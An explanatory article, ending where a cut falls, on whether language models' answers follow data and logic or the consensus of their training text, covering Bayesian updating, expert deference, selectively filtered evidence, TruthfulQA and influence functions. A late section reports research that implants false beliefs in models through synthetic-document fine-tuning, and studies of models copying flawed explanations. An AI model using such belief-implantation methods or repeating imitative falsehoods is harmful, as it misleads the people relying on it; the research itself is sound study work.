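# Whether a language model's conclusions follow logic and data or the opinions in its training text

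## How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time, using patterns it has learned from a very large collection of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Almost a billion people now use general-purpose AI systems, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 independent experts. People ask chatbots whether a medicine works, why a bank failed or how fast the seas will rise.

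A language model's reply that a claim is true may depend on the evidence, so that different evidence would have produced a different reply. Or it may repeat the view of most authors in the model's *training text*, the documents the model was trained on before anyone used it. The reply usually looks the same either way, because authors often base their views on the evidence.

Four things shape a language model's answer: learning to predict the training text, later training on human ratings and on tasks with checkable answers, the material in the prompt, and any reasoning the model writes out before it answers. Each can introduce opinion as well as evidence.

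An example shows how testimony, arguments and data differ. Suppose someone asks whether a certain herbal supplement improves sleep. (The supplement and all figures about it are invented.) A friend swears by the capsules, and a clinic's website recommends them. Both are *testimony*, a statement that the claim is true without the grounds for it. *Expert consensus*, or agreement among specialists, is also a form of testimony, and it is some evidence for the claim. An *argument* gives reasons, such as that the herb contains a compound that calms nerve cells and so should help people fall asleep. *Data* are observations or measurements that bear on the claim, rather than anyone's verdict on it. In this example, 400 poor sleepers took either the supplement or a dummy pill for eight weeks, and both groups averaged 6 hours 10 minutes of sleep a night.

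A single document can contain text from several of these categories. A report of that trial would include a table of data, a discussion that argues from the table, and a conclusion that newspapers can repeat without the table. Even someone who reads only the table trusts that the researchers measured what they reported.

### Predicting the next word

Pre-training, the first and largest stage, consists of prediction. Software splits the training text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. At each point the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its *weights*, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The usual penalty for a single prediction is

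loss = −log P(next token | the tokens before it)

and training lowers the average of this penalty over trillions of tokens.

Suppose 100 training passages begin "Research shows that the supplement", and 90 continue with "helps" and 10 with "fails". The average penalty is smallest when the model's probabilities match those frequencies, 0.9 for "helps" and 0.1 for "fails", so training pushes the model toward them.

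But the prediction also depends on the preceding text, which the formula shows after the bar. Suppose the ten passages that continue with "fails" all follow a table in which both groups slept equally long, and the other ninety do not. The model then gets a much lower penalty if its prediction depends on the table. It could memorise ten such tables, but with millions of tables on thousands of subjects, a general rule for drawing conclusions from figures would do better, and would also work on tables that were not in the training text. The objective rewards such a rule wherever it improves prediction, but does not guarantee that training will find one.

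### What the training text holds

Most developers publish little about their training text. The Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, is an exception. Anyone can inspect the training data for one family of its models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the full composition. The main training mix has about 5.9 trillion tokens, of which 76.1% come from web pages, 13.6% from academic documents, 6.9% from computer code, 2.6% from mathematical web pages, and 0.9% from research papers with their mathematical notation intact. Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks together supply 0.04%.

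The training text of a model like this includes much besides opinion, such as proofs whose steps a reader can check, programs that either run or fail, and papers with methods and tables. The text about the supplement might include sellers' pages, forum threads, the trial report and an essay on the herb's chemistry. We therefore can't tell which parts of the text an answer depends on just from knowing that the model learned from text.

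The most common view in a training mix may not be the most common view online, and it may be even further from the most common view among specialists. Ettinger and colleagues first removed exact copies of web pages, which eliminated 67% of the pages, and then removed near-copies and repeated passages. This would reduce a thousand copies of one press release about the supplement to a single copy, but it would keep a thousand blog posts written in different words. The team then used an automatic score to rank pages by quality within each topic and deliberately repeated the best ones, which could appear up to seven times. In one of their examples, the lowest-scoring 40% are dropped. They also raised the share of science, mathematics and software pages, because small test models performed better with more of them.

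### Later training

After pre-training, a model reliably does little except continue text. Developers then train it further. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare or rate answers, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics or programming and receives a reward when an automatic check finds the result correct.

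These methods reward different things. A rater who reads a reply about the supplement has probably never seen the trial, and may reward the reply for being clear, cautious or in line with what the rater already believes. An automatic checker tests whether an answer is correct. It can confirm, for example, that a model has worked out the average difference between two columns of sleep times. But nobody has a checker for whether the supplement works, so models are rewarded most directly for being right in mathematics and code. Only tests can show how far the habits they learn there carry over to medicine or history.

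Recent models get both kinds of training. Ettinger and colleagues trained their "Think" model on worked examples with long written reasoning, then on pairs of better and worse answers, then with reinforcement learning on tasks with and without automatic checks. They had already included some written reasoning in a stage between pre-training and these three.

### The prompt and written reasoning

The *prompt* is everything given to the model when it answers: the question, the earlier conversation, the developer's instructions, and any documents or search results the software has fetched. The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, but every prediction depends on it. The model's *prior answer* is the one it gives when the prompt contains only the question. An *update* is a change in the model's answer or confidence after new material enters the prompt.

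When a chatbot searches for the supplement, the results added to its prompt may include the table from the trial, a line from a health website that calls the product effective, or five such lines that all go back to one press release. If the chatbot then changes its answer, it has responded to something in those results, but the change alone does not show whether that was the measurements or the websites' opinions.

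Many current models also produce *written reasoning*, or chain of thought, before the final answer. The model predicts each step from the text so far, including its earlier steps, so an intermediate result can affect the conclusion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without written reasoning answered "sugar cube" and gave strained explanations of how each line fit. A reasoning model listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the clues and chose a coffee bean.

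A model asked about the supplement could write down the two averages, subtract them and find no difference. It could also write that most sleep clinics recommend the product and conclude that it works. Written reasoning can therefore rely entirely on what others have said. Because the steps are also predicted text, their presence does not prove that the answer depended on them.

### The consensus machine and its rival

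People who agree on these mechanics still disagree about what they imply. One interpretation is that a language model returns the most likely view in its training text. *GPTs and Hallucination* (2024), by Jim Waldo and Soline Boussard of Harvard, gives the example of a model that completes "grass is" with "green" because that word most often follows, regardless of the colour of any actual grass. The paper compares this with crowdsourcing and contrasts it with science, which places its trust in experiment and review. The Decoder covered their work under the headline *LLMs are 'consensus machines' similar to crowdsourcing, Harvard study finds*.

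Waldo and Boussard expected models to do well on subjects where many authors agree and badly on obscure or disputed ones. They gave four models five prompts every week for about a month in spring 2024. When asked for papers on an obscure topic in materials physics, the models rarely gave a fully accurate citation, and ChatGPT-4 sometimes named researchers who had published together but credited them with a paper they had not written. This result matches the prediction, but it is equally consistent with a model that weighs evidence, since such a model would also make mistakes on a topic where it had seen almost no evidence. Five prompts are also a small sample.

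Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg, who write on strategy and management, argue in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024) that a model's true answers are a by-product of true claims appearing more often than false ones in its training text. They imagine a model trained in 1633 on everything written by then. Asked about Galileo's claim that the earth goes round the sun, it would call the claim delusional, because the works of Aristotle, Ptolemy and their followers would far outnumber the few texts supporting it. They think giving a model selected sources would not help much, because its output would still reflect what particular experts had said.

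The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather uses the same label in a milder sense. In Skeptical Science's *Consensus machines* (2025), he describes three layers: expectations from pre-training, preferences from later training, and evidence in the prompt, which can override what the model learned earlier. He says the result is usually a mainstream answer, which he mostly welcomes.

In *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, Betz and Richardson simulated a society of authors with known beliefs and trained models on what the authors wrote. The models aggregated the individual authors' judgments, which gives the picture some support. But aggregated judgments can be inconsistent even when every author is consistent, a problem known as the discursive dilemma. Suppose three authors consider whether the herb calms nerve cells, whether calming nerve cells improves sleep, and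 whether the supplement therefore works, which they accept only if they accept both premises. Anna accepts both premises, Ben accepts only the first, and Carla accepts only the second, so Ben and Carla reject the conclusion. A majority then accepts each premise but rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Betz and Richardson also propose a remedy in which models improve their own beliefs to reduce such incoherence.

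The rival view is that training to predict text and solve problems has produced procedures that can weigh evidence, including evidence that first appears in the prompt. Felin and Holweg name several opponents who lean this way. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, holds that large language models are already intelligent. Felipe Csaszar and colleagues expect models to help make business strategy. Benjamin Manning and colleagues make the most relevant claim, that models can both propose and test hypotheses in social science.

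The best evidence that a language model can follow logic, rather than repeat common opinion, comes from its success on new problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in July 2025 models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The contest sets new problems each year, so the training text held no majority answer to repeat. Felin and Holweg wrote before this result, about earlier models, and allowed that future systems might do what they thought only people could. But a proof needs no measurements, so success with proofs doesn't show how a model handles data from a sleep trial.

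### Where the two pictures come apart

A model that follows logic and data should answer differently from one that follows the opinions in its training text only when the data and the consensus conflict. Suppose nine in ten authors in the training text recommend a supplement, and someone then adds material to a question about it.

| Added to the question | If the model returns the consensus | If the model weighs evidence |
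|---|---|---|
| The trial's figures without a verdict: both groups slept 6 h 10 min | Still "it helps" | A move towards "no effect" |
| The same figures, altered so that the supplement group slept 40 minutes longer | Still "it helps" | A move towards "it helps" |
| Ten more recommendations from people who saw no new evidence | A firmer "it helps" | Little change |

The predictions on the left are those of the strict version of the consensus picture. Hausfather's version allows the answer to move towards whatever the fetched sources support. To distinguish this version from the rival picture, one has to separate the figures in those sources from the conclusions drawn from them.

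Felin and Holweg can object to the right-hand column that when a model draws the correct conclusion from a table, it is repeating the way reports with such tables usually end. This objection is strong if the model fails when the figures or the subject are unfamiliar. If the model still answers correctly for invented supplements and altered numbers, the two accounts predict the same behaviour and differ only in what they call it.

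Felin and Holweg's question to the model of 1633 includes no observations, so the model has to answer from what it learned in training. A better test would add what Galileo saw through his telescope, such as the full set of phases of Venus, which Ptolemy's system cannot produce, and check whether the answer changed. Their other example is powered flight. The scientist Joseph LeConte argued in 1888 that people would never fly, because no bird above 50 pounds could. The consensus against flight had data behind it, and Felin and Holweg say that nobody who fitted belief to the evidence of the time should have expected the Wright brothers to succeed, so a model that weighed that evidence well would also have been wrong.

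A recent medical experiment shows that the content of added material matters. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) takes exam questions on which eight answers from one model all agreed, and repeats them with retrieved evidence against the agreed answer. Across three sets of questions, the majority answer changed in 14.0 to 26.5% of the cases where it had been wrong and in 3.3 to 5.5% of those where it had been right. An instruction to play devil's advocate, with no documents, changed none of 746 answers, and irrelevant documents changed 1.0% of the wrong ones. Most wrong answers stayed the same even with relevant evidence. Because only 13.4 to 22.3% of the unanimous answers were wrong initially, the evidence probably changed about as many right answers as wrong ones. The experiment measures a model's agreement with itself, not what doctors or authors believe. Medical documents also tend to include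 conclusions alongside their measurements, and a model that merely copied those conclusions could show the same gap if the literature contradicts wrong answers more often than right ones.

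## What would count as following the evidence

A trial in which the supplement made no difference should move a model towards "no effect". How far it should move depends on the other information the model has, including the many authors who recommend the capsules. Bayes' rule, from probability theory, gives the exact way to combine the trial result with that information.

### How much opinions and data should count

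Bayes' rule is easiest to use with *odds*, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and 70% is 7 to 3. When a new observation comes in,

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The observation supports the claim if the ratio is above 1, counts against it if the ratio is below 1, and should not change confidence in it if the ratio is exactly 1. Researchers often use the logarithm of the odds, or *log-odds*, because it turns multiplication into addition and makes small shifts in confidence easier to compare.

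An expert's opinion is an observation too. Suppose a sleep specialist is right 70% of the time, about true and false claims alike. She endorses a true claim with probability 0.7 and a false one with probability 0.3, so her endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. If someone starts at even odds and hears five such experts agree, each of whom reached her view independently, the odds become

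(0.7/0.3)^5 ≈ 69 to 1

which is a probability of 98.6%. Consensus is therefore evidence, and a model that gives it weight is not making a mistake.

But the odds reach 69 to 1 only if the five experts are independent. If they all repeat one textbook chapter, the endorsements after the first add nothing, and the odds stay at 2.3 to 1, or 70%. If they rely on two separate sources, the odds are 5.4 to 1. The weight of the evidence depends on the number of separate sources, so a thousand blog posts that reword one press release deserve about as much weight as the press release.

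If the five experts are independent, a trial result with a likelihood ratio of 1 to 100 against the claim lowers the odds from 69 to 1 to 0.69 to 1, a probability of about 41%. If the experts all repeat one source, the same result lowers the probability to about 2%. A model that replies "it's close, but probably not" after reading the trial would be right in the first case but would greatly overstate the supplement's chances in the second. A sixth independent expert would raise the probability in the first case to 62%.

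A ratio like 1 to 100 comes from comparing how probable the result is under each possibility. Suppose the invented trial had 200 people in each group, and sleep times had a standard deviation of 60 minutes. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of 60 × √(2/200) = 6 minutes. If the supplement really adds 18 minutes a night, a difference of zero is three standard errors from the expected result. On a bell curve, that result is e^(−4.5), or about 1/90, times as probable as it would be if the supplement did nothing. If the claim is only that the supplement adds 5 minutes, the ratio is 1 to 1.4, and the same trial should barely change a model's confidence. The claim therefore has to be specified exactly before anyone can say how much a model's confidence should have changed.

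### When the grounds replace the verdict

The calculation with five experts assumed that they had not seen the trial. If they had read it and had no other evidence, their opinions would add nothing for someone who had also read it.

In *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, explains this with a garden sprinkler. The sprinkler runs for 10% of the night, and while it runs the pavement is slippery with probability 90%. Someone who knows only that it is night should therefore put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should say 90%, and finding out that it is also night leaves the figure at 90%, because night makes the pavement slippery only by way of the sprinkler. Experts are in a similar position. If a claim is true, there tends to be evidence for it, and experts form their beliefs by looking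 at that evidence. So for someone who has all the same evidence,

P(claim | evidence, expert opinion) = P(claim | evidence)

Testimony adds no further evidence once someone has directly examined the grounds for it. This is called *screening off*. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio for the data and opinions together is the ratio for the data multiplied by the ratio for the opinions given the data. When the opinions rest on the data alone, the second ratio is 1.

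Counting an expert's opinion as well as the evidence it rests on is *double counting*. Suppose a favourable trial of a supplement has a likelihood ratio of 10 to 1, and three experts who have read only that trial endorse the supplement. Starting from even odds, the odds that the supplement works should be 10 to 1. Someone who also counts each endorsement as a likelihood ratio of about 2.3 gets 127 to 1.

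Language models are especially prone to this mistake because a model's prior answer already reflects the expert opinions in its training text. If five independent experts in that text brought the odds to 69 to 1 and the prompt then quotes the same five, the odds should stay at 69 to 1. Multiplying by 69 again would give about 4,800 to 1. A model has no list of whose opinions went into its prior answer, so it can't easily check whether a quoted expert's opinion is already included.

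In practice, an argument rarely screens off authority completely. Yudkowsky points out that a good authority is more likely to know about any counterevidence, and that judging a step in an argument may take intuitions that come only with decades of work. He would trust the physicist E. T. Jaynes on probability slightly more than himself, though he has found a small algebra mistake in one of Jaynes's books. The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that the arguments people publish are often a small fraction of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, and said his advice fails for global warming because so many observations bear on it that someone who tries to check them all will do worse than someone who tries to pick the right authority.

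### Replacing one's own reasons, or adding to them

Philosophers disagree about how a layperson who has their own reasons should treat an expert's judgement. Linda Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* (2012) defends *preemption*, an idea she takes from Joseph Raz's work on political authority. On this view, the fact that an authority believes something replaces the layperson's other reasons rather than being added to them. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes a companion principle, content-independence, under which the layperson would have had reason to believe the opposite if the authority had believed it.

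The layperson still has their own reasons. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, explains this with Zagzebski's example of a driver at a red light, who may still be in a hurry but does not weigh the hurry against the law. Lackey says the authority's word screens off the driver's other reasons. Yudkowsky uses the term in the opposite direction, to describe how evidence makes an opinion redundant, while Zagzebski's view is about which reasons a person ought to use.

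The main argument for preemption, which Raz devised, is that a layperson who forms their own view and then gives the expert's some extra weight will sometimes still overrule the expert, and in those cases keeps their own, higher rate of error. Suppose an expert is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and a layperson on 60%, independently. They disagree on 42% of questions, and the expert is right in six out of seven of those disagreements. A layperson who overrules the expert in a random half of them will be right on 75% of all questions, compared with 90% for one who always defers. Zagzebski also cites experiments with a light that flashes green 75% of the time. Rats always bet on green and are right 75% of the time, while people bet on green about 75% of the time and are right only 62.5% of the time.

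Jennifer Lackey replies that none of this requires the layperson to set their own reasons aside. They could weigh the expert's word against those reasons and find the expert's word stronger every time. The expert's word has a ratio of 9 to 1 and the layperson's own judgement 1.5 to 1, so when they disagree the odds favour the expert by 6 to 1. A layperson who weighs both therefore always sides with the expert and is right 90% of the time, the same as one who simply defers. But the one who weighs both also knows to be 93% confident when the two agree and 86% when they disagree, while the one who defers is 90% confident throughout.

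The philosopher Katherine Dormandy makes a general version of this argument, that an authority's belief plus an independent reason supports a claim better than the authority's belief alone. Jäger (2022) reports it in *Epistemic Authority*, a handbook chapter with the same title as Zagzebski's book. Defenders of preemption answer that the expert has probably already considered the layperson's reasons, so adding them would count them twice. Jäger thinks this is often true but that we can't assume it in general.

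Lackey also asks how preemption could let someone reject an outrageous claim. Zagzebski's answer is that a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour stops being an authority. But a patient can see that the order is absurd only by comparing it with what they already know about pills, and Lackey says that this is weighing evidence. Preemption also gives no guidance when two authorities contradict each other. She would treat experts as advisers, as a jury does when it hears expert witnesses from both sides. Advisers need to be able to give their grounds. In one of her examples, an oncologist relies only on a colleague's word when she tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. The oncologist may well know the diagnosis, but she can't answer the patient's questions about it, and Lackey argues that she should not assert it flatly.

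Some defenders have narrowed the view. Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann say that an authority's word stops replacing a layperson's reasons once the layperson has a method at least as good as the authority's. If an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible, but a layperson looks up on a clear night and sees nothing, the question is no longer one for the astronomer alone. Jäger finds this odd, because the astronomer would lose authority over the question even if the layperson did see the comet. Augusto Kern Hexsel defends a restricted version in which people may rationally disagree with authorities only in a limited range of cases. Jäger also notes that moderate critics of the view accept full deference when the layperson is clueless and the authority is known to be very reliable.

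A language model doesn't quite fit either role. It has read more widely than any single expert and can follow a table of sleep times or a short proof, so on many questions it is unlike a clueless layperson. But it usually can't examine the patient or watch for the comet, and its judgement is seldom independent of the experts' because it learned from their writing. When its prior answer agrees with theirs, the agreement may add no evidence, and in that case raising its confidence from 90% to 93% would be a mistake. Lackey's account fits a model best when the prompt contains new data that the model can read and the experts haven't seen. Something close to preemption is more sensible when a question depends on clinical experience or unpublished results.

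### Evidence chosen by an advocate

Data can mislead as well, if somebody with a conclusion in mind decides which data to show. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, imagines a coin that comes up heads either two thirds or one third of the time, with both equally likely at first. Someone flips it ten times and says that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. He argues that the right conclusion could be almost anything, because it depends on how the speaker chose which flips to report. Three possible rules show how wide the range is:

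| How the speaker chose the flips | Likelihood ratio for a heads bias | Probability of a heads bias |
|---|---|---|
| Picked flips 4, 6 and 9 in advance, and reports them whatever they show | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| Wants to suggest a heads bias, and names any three heads | 1.4 to 1 | 59% |
| Names every head and leaves out the tails | 1 to 16 | 6% |

The speaker says the same true words in every row. A listener has to consider how likely someone following the speaker's rule would be to say them, and a listener who doesn't know the rule has to guess.

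The same arithmetic applies to research. Suppose a small study of the supplement comes out in its favour with probability 0.7 if the supplement works and 0.5 if it doesn't. If three studies drawn at random are all favourable, the likelihood ratio is (0.7/0.5)^3, or about 2.7. Now suppose a seller has twenty studies and shows the three best. Even if the supplement is useless, the chance that at least three of the twenty are favourable is 99.98%. The seller could almost certainly show three favourable studies whether or not the supplement works, so the ratio is about 1. A buyer who starts at 50% and treats the three as a random draw will move to 73%, when the estimate should stay at about 50%.

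Being persuaded by data differs formally from being argued into a view. Data support a claim to the extent that the results are more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. An advocate's selection supports a claim only to the extent that the advocate would have had trouble finding such material if the claim were false. The complete set of studies would have been informative, because fourteen favourable results out of twenty give 5.2 to 1 for the supplement, while ten out of twenty give 5.7 to 1 against it.

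A weak case from an advocate can even count against the claim. If buyers know that there are twenty studies and that the seller always shows every favourable one, then showing only three means the other seventeen were unfavourable, and the ratio is about 1 to 2,150. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away*, a note on Gwern.net, models arguments as draws from a bell curve and reaches a similar conclusion about listeners who expect the best available data and get something worse. In a comment on his own post, Yudkowsky says that a listener's confidence should rise with each good point an advocate makes, since more may follow, and drop sharply when the advocate stops, because the listener then knows that no more are coming.

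He also warns, in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, against dismissing every unwelcome argument because its evidence was selected. Someone who knows a dispute well already knows the best evidence for their own side, so a new fact from an opponent still counts. Caution is most useful to someone hearing about a subject for the first time and from only one side. A language model will have read both sides of most famous controversies, but it won't have any information about the other seventeen studies of an obscure supplement.

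If every step of a proof is valid, it doesn't matter that an advocate chose which proof to present. Bayes' rule in its usual form assumes a reasoner who has already worked out everything that follows from what they know. No person or model has done this, so a sound argument can rightly change an answer without any new data. A longer or more confident version of the same argument shouldn't change the answer any further.

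### The working criterion

In the post *The Bottom Line*, Yudkowsky compares two people writing about which of two boxes holds a diamond. A curious inquirer studies the markings on the boxes and ends with a probability. A hired arguer makes the case for the box whose owner paid more. If the markings had been different, the inquirer would have written a different probability, while the arguer would have given different reasons for the same conclusion.

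A model is following the evidence on a question if its answer changes when the data change and the opinions stay fixed, but doesn't change when only rhetoric or uninformative opinion changes. An opinion is uninformative when its likelihood ratio is about 1, meaning that the person would be about as likely to express it whether the claim was true or false. One more person repeating the same textbook is an example. Another independent expert's opinion is informative, and a model that ignored it would also be failing to follow the evidence.

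The size of the change matters as well as its direction. A model that drops from 98.6% to 95% after the trial with a ratio of 1 to 100 has moved in the right direction, but its odds have fallen from 69 to 19, a factor of less than 4 instead of 100. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) tests models against requirements of this kind: support should raise confidence, contrary evidence should lower it, irrelevant text should leave it unchanged, and stronger support should raise it more. The models met these requirements only in part.

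A further rule applies before any evidence arrives. A reasoner's present confidence must equal the average of the confidence they expect to have later:

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

Here H is the claim and E is a possible result. Mathematicians call this the law of total expectation, and *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an entry on the LessWrong site, concludes from it that absence of evidence is evidence of absence. Suppose a model is 70% confident in the supplement before reading one of the small studies. Its probability of a favourable result should be 0.64, which would raise its confidence to 77%, and its probability of an unfavourable one should be 0.36, which would lower its confidence to 58%. The average, weighted by probability, is the original 70%. If the model instead rose to 77% after a favourable result but stayed at 70% after an unfavourable one, its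 expected gain in confidence would be more than four points before the result was even known.

Testers can use this rule without knowing whether the supplement works, by showing the model both results and checking whether the two changes in its confidence balance. The rule also applies to rhetoric. If a model could predict that another ten enthusiastic reviews would make it more confident, and the reviewers would write them whether or not the supplement works, reading them should not change its confidence.

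Finally, the criterion concerns the evidence a model had when it answered. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that an update should be judged by that evidence, even if the new answer turns out to be wrong. Good evidence sometimes points to a false conclusion. If true and false claims are equally common, and five independent experts are each right 70% of the time, about one in seventy of the claims they all endorse will be false. Accuracy scores alone can't show whether a model reasoned well. A model that believed the experts would have done nothing wrong even when the claim was false, and one that adopted a user's unsupported guess would have reasoned badly even if the guess was correct.

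### Where the criterion can mislead

A model might meet this criterion by following a shallow rule, such as saying that a treatment works whenever the treated group has the larger average. It would respond to changed figures and ignore praise from customers, but it would not assess how strong the evidence was.

Kim and colleagues found a related weakness when they gave models explanations that reached the correct answer through a guess, a vague memory or faulty reasoning. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, answered 84.6% of one set of trivia questions correctly with no help, 87.9% with genuine evidence, and 97.1% with these flawed explanations. GPT-4o went from 94% to 99% on a smaller sample. The models apparently copied the answer and made little use of the reasons. Their stated confidence did not rise with their accuracy, so it remains possible that they detected the poor support but used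 the answer anyway.

Testers can detect a shallow rule by varying something it ignores. In a trial of 400 people, an average gain of 18 minutes favours an 18-minute effect by 90 to 1, but in a trial of six people, the same gain favours it by only 1.07 to 1. A model that only compares averages will give both trials the same answer. Testers can also switch to an outcome where lower is better, such as minutes spent awake, or let the participants choose their own group. Each variation rules out some shallow rules, but no finite set of variations rules out all of them.

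The other main objection comes from the dispute about preemption. A model that keeps to the experts' view when the data change fails the criterion, but it may be right to do so if it judges the evidence less well than they do. Suppose a model can tell a positive trial from a failed one only 60% of the time. Its reading of a trial, however strong the trial is, should then change the odds by a factor of at most 1.5 (0.6 to 0.4). If the agreement of five independent experts puts the odds that a supplement works at 69 to 1, a reading of "no effect" should lower them only to about 46 to 1, and the model should go on recommending the supplement.

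This objection is valid, but testers can check whether it applies. They can ask the model what the table shows, without mentioning experts or whether the supplement works. If the model reads such tables correctly nearly every time and still sides with the experts, weak judgement doesn't justify its deference. Some deference would be reasonable if the experts had seen the failed trial and recommended the supplement anyway, because they might know of a flaw in the trial. A cleaner test would therefore use expert opinions given before the trial.

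A model may also be right to discount the table. If there is a 10% chance that someone made it up to look like a failed trial, its likelihood ratio weakens from 1:100 to about 1:9. With five independent experts in favour, the right answer is then 88%, compared with 41% if the table is fully trusted. A model that barely changes its answer may be giving the data too little weight or may be allowing for an unreliable source, and testers can't tell which unless they also ask it how likely the figures are to be genuine.

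## Studies that trace or change the training text

Rewriting the table in a prompt doesn't separate the evidence from the opinion in the training text that shaped the model's prior answer. Some researchers therefore trace an answer back to particular training documents, add documents to the training text and test what the model comes to believe, or leave out everything written after a chosen date.

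### Repeating common mistakes

The best-known evidence that models copy popular opinion comes from *TruthfulQA*, a test that Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2021. It has 817 questions, on subjects such as health, law and finance, that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. One question is what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. The answer "they get arthritis" is an *imitative falsehood*, a false answer that a model gives because such answers are likely in its training text.

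As models get better at prediction, they should make fewer ordinary mistakes but produce more imitative falsehoods, because they reproduce misconceptions more faithfully. Lin and colleagues found that larger models were less truthful in most of the model families they tested. A version of the open model GPT-J with 6 billion parameters (weights) was 17% less truthful than a relative with 125 million. The best model, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, against 94% for people. When the team changed a few words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, the larger models did better than the smaller ones, so the form of the questions does not explain the larger models' lower truthfulness.

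These scores exaggerate how often models of that time repeated misconceptions, because the team wrote the questions to make models answer wrongly and dropped many that GPT-3 got right. Dropping those questions could also make GPT-3 look worse than smaller models in its family. It doesn't explain the result for GPT-J, because the team didn't use GPT-J's answers to choose the questions.

OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on this test after pre-training, but much better after further training on human feedback. The questions and answers have been online since 2021, so a newer model may have memorized them. Even without memorization, a high score would be weak evidence of reasoning, because the reference answers are mostly what specialists believe. A model could get full marks by repeating expert consensus instead of popular opinion, without considering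 any data.

### Tracing an answer to documents

*Influence methods* estimate how much each training document contributed to an answer. The direct way would be to remove one document, train the model again and see how the probability of the answer changed, but doing this for every document would take millions of training runs. *Influence functions* approximate the result using only the finished model. They estimate how much the log-probability of an answer would rise if one document had counted slightly more in training:

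influence ≈ g(answer) · H⁻¹ · g(document)

Here g(document) is the direction in which the weights must move to make the document more probable, and g(answer) is the same for the answer. If the two directions are similar, learning the document also made the answer more likely. The matrix H describes how steeply the training penalty rises as the weights move away from their final values, so the formula accounts for how much a change in the weights would disrupt what the model learned from other text. A document can score highly without sharing any wording with the answer.

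Laura Ruis and colleagues applied this method in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They took two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and ranked 5 million pre-training documents by their influence on the models' answers to factual questions and simple mathematics problems, such as finding the slope of a line. For the factual questions, the answer appeared among the most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the mathematics problems, the figures were 7.4% and 0%.

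The model's answer to each factual question depended on a mostly separate set of documents. But a document that influenced its answer to one slope problem tended to influence its answers to other slope problems with different numbers. Many of these documents showed how to get a solution, using a formula or computer code.

A model that looked up answers would need documents containing the right numbers, so this result is evidence, at least for mathematics, against the strict view that a model only repeats the consensus in its training text. Even if the model copied the method, its answer still depends on the numbers in the problem.

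The result is harder to extend to medicine. Asking whether the supplement works, with no table in the prompt, is closer to asking the model to recall a fact, and documents that state the answer matter more for recalled facts. Because each document is scored as a whole, the score also can't separate the influence of a trial report's table from that of its concluding sentence. The ranking is approximate and covered only a small part of the training text.

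### Learning which sources to trust

*Implicit Meta-Learning May Lead Language Models to Trust More Reliable Sources*, first published in 2023 under a different title, describes an experiment by Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues. The experiment suggests that training can lead a model to give some documents more weight than others. A model that gave every document equal weight would end up with the majority view.

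In one study, researchers replaced the names of well-known people with random strings of letters. They first trained a model on definitions saying which person each string stood for, along with questions and answers about that person. Each definition began with one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with one tag agreed with the questions and answers, and those with the other contradicted them. The researchers then trained the model only on new definitions, some with each tag, without showing which were correct.

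When the team then asked about the new strings, the model relied more on definitions with the tag that had been reliable before, even though nobody had told it what the tags meant. The same process could teach a model to give a medical journal more weight than a seller's website, even if sellers' pages about the supplement outnumber journal articles.

But during training, a source counts as reliable only to the extent that it agrees with the rest of the text. If most documents repeat a mistake, the one source that corrects it will look unreliable. The tags in the experiment were also perfectly consistent, whereas a real journal is sometimes wrong and a seller is sometimes right.

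In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Stewart Slocum and colleagues tested how firmly training can implant a false belief in a language model. Their main method was *synthetic document fine-tuning*. One model writes many documents, such as news stories and textbook pages, set in an imagined world where a false claim is true, and the researchers train another model on them. They checked whether the trained model used the claim in related tasks, whether it kept to the claim when challenged, and whether its internal activity resembled its activity for facts it really knew.

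Beliefs implanted by training on synthetic documents often passed these checks, while those implanted by instructions in a prompt or by direct edits to a few of the weights were much shallower. The main exceptions were claims that contradicted basic knowledge of the world. Models gave these up more easily under questioning, and the researchers could tell them apart from real knowledge using the model's internal activity.

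A model can acquire a belief from text with no real observation behind it. But this doesn't prove that it merely counts statements, because synthetic documents can include made-up evidence as well as made-up conclusions. A careful person who read thousands of reports of successful trials of the supplement, and had no reason to suspect forgery, would also believe that it worked. The resistance to implausible claims is also ambiguous. Those claims may have conflicted with other things the model had learned, or the training data may have contained more text against them. Training one copy of a model on endorsements of an invented drug, and another on tables from invented trials, would better separate the effect of repeated opinions from the effect of evidence.

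### Models that stop at a date

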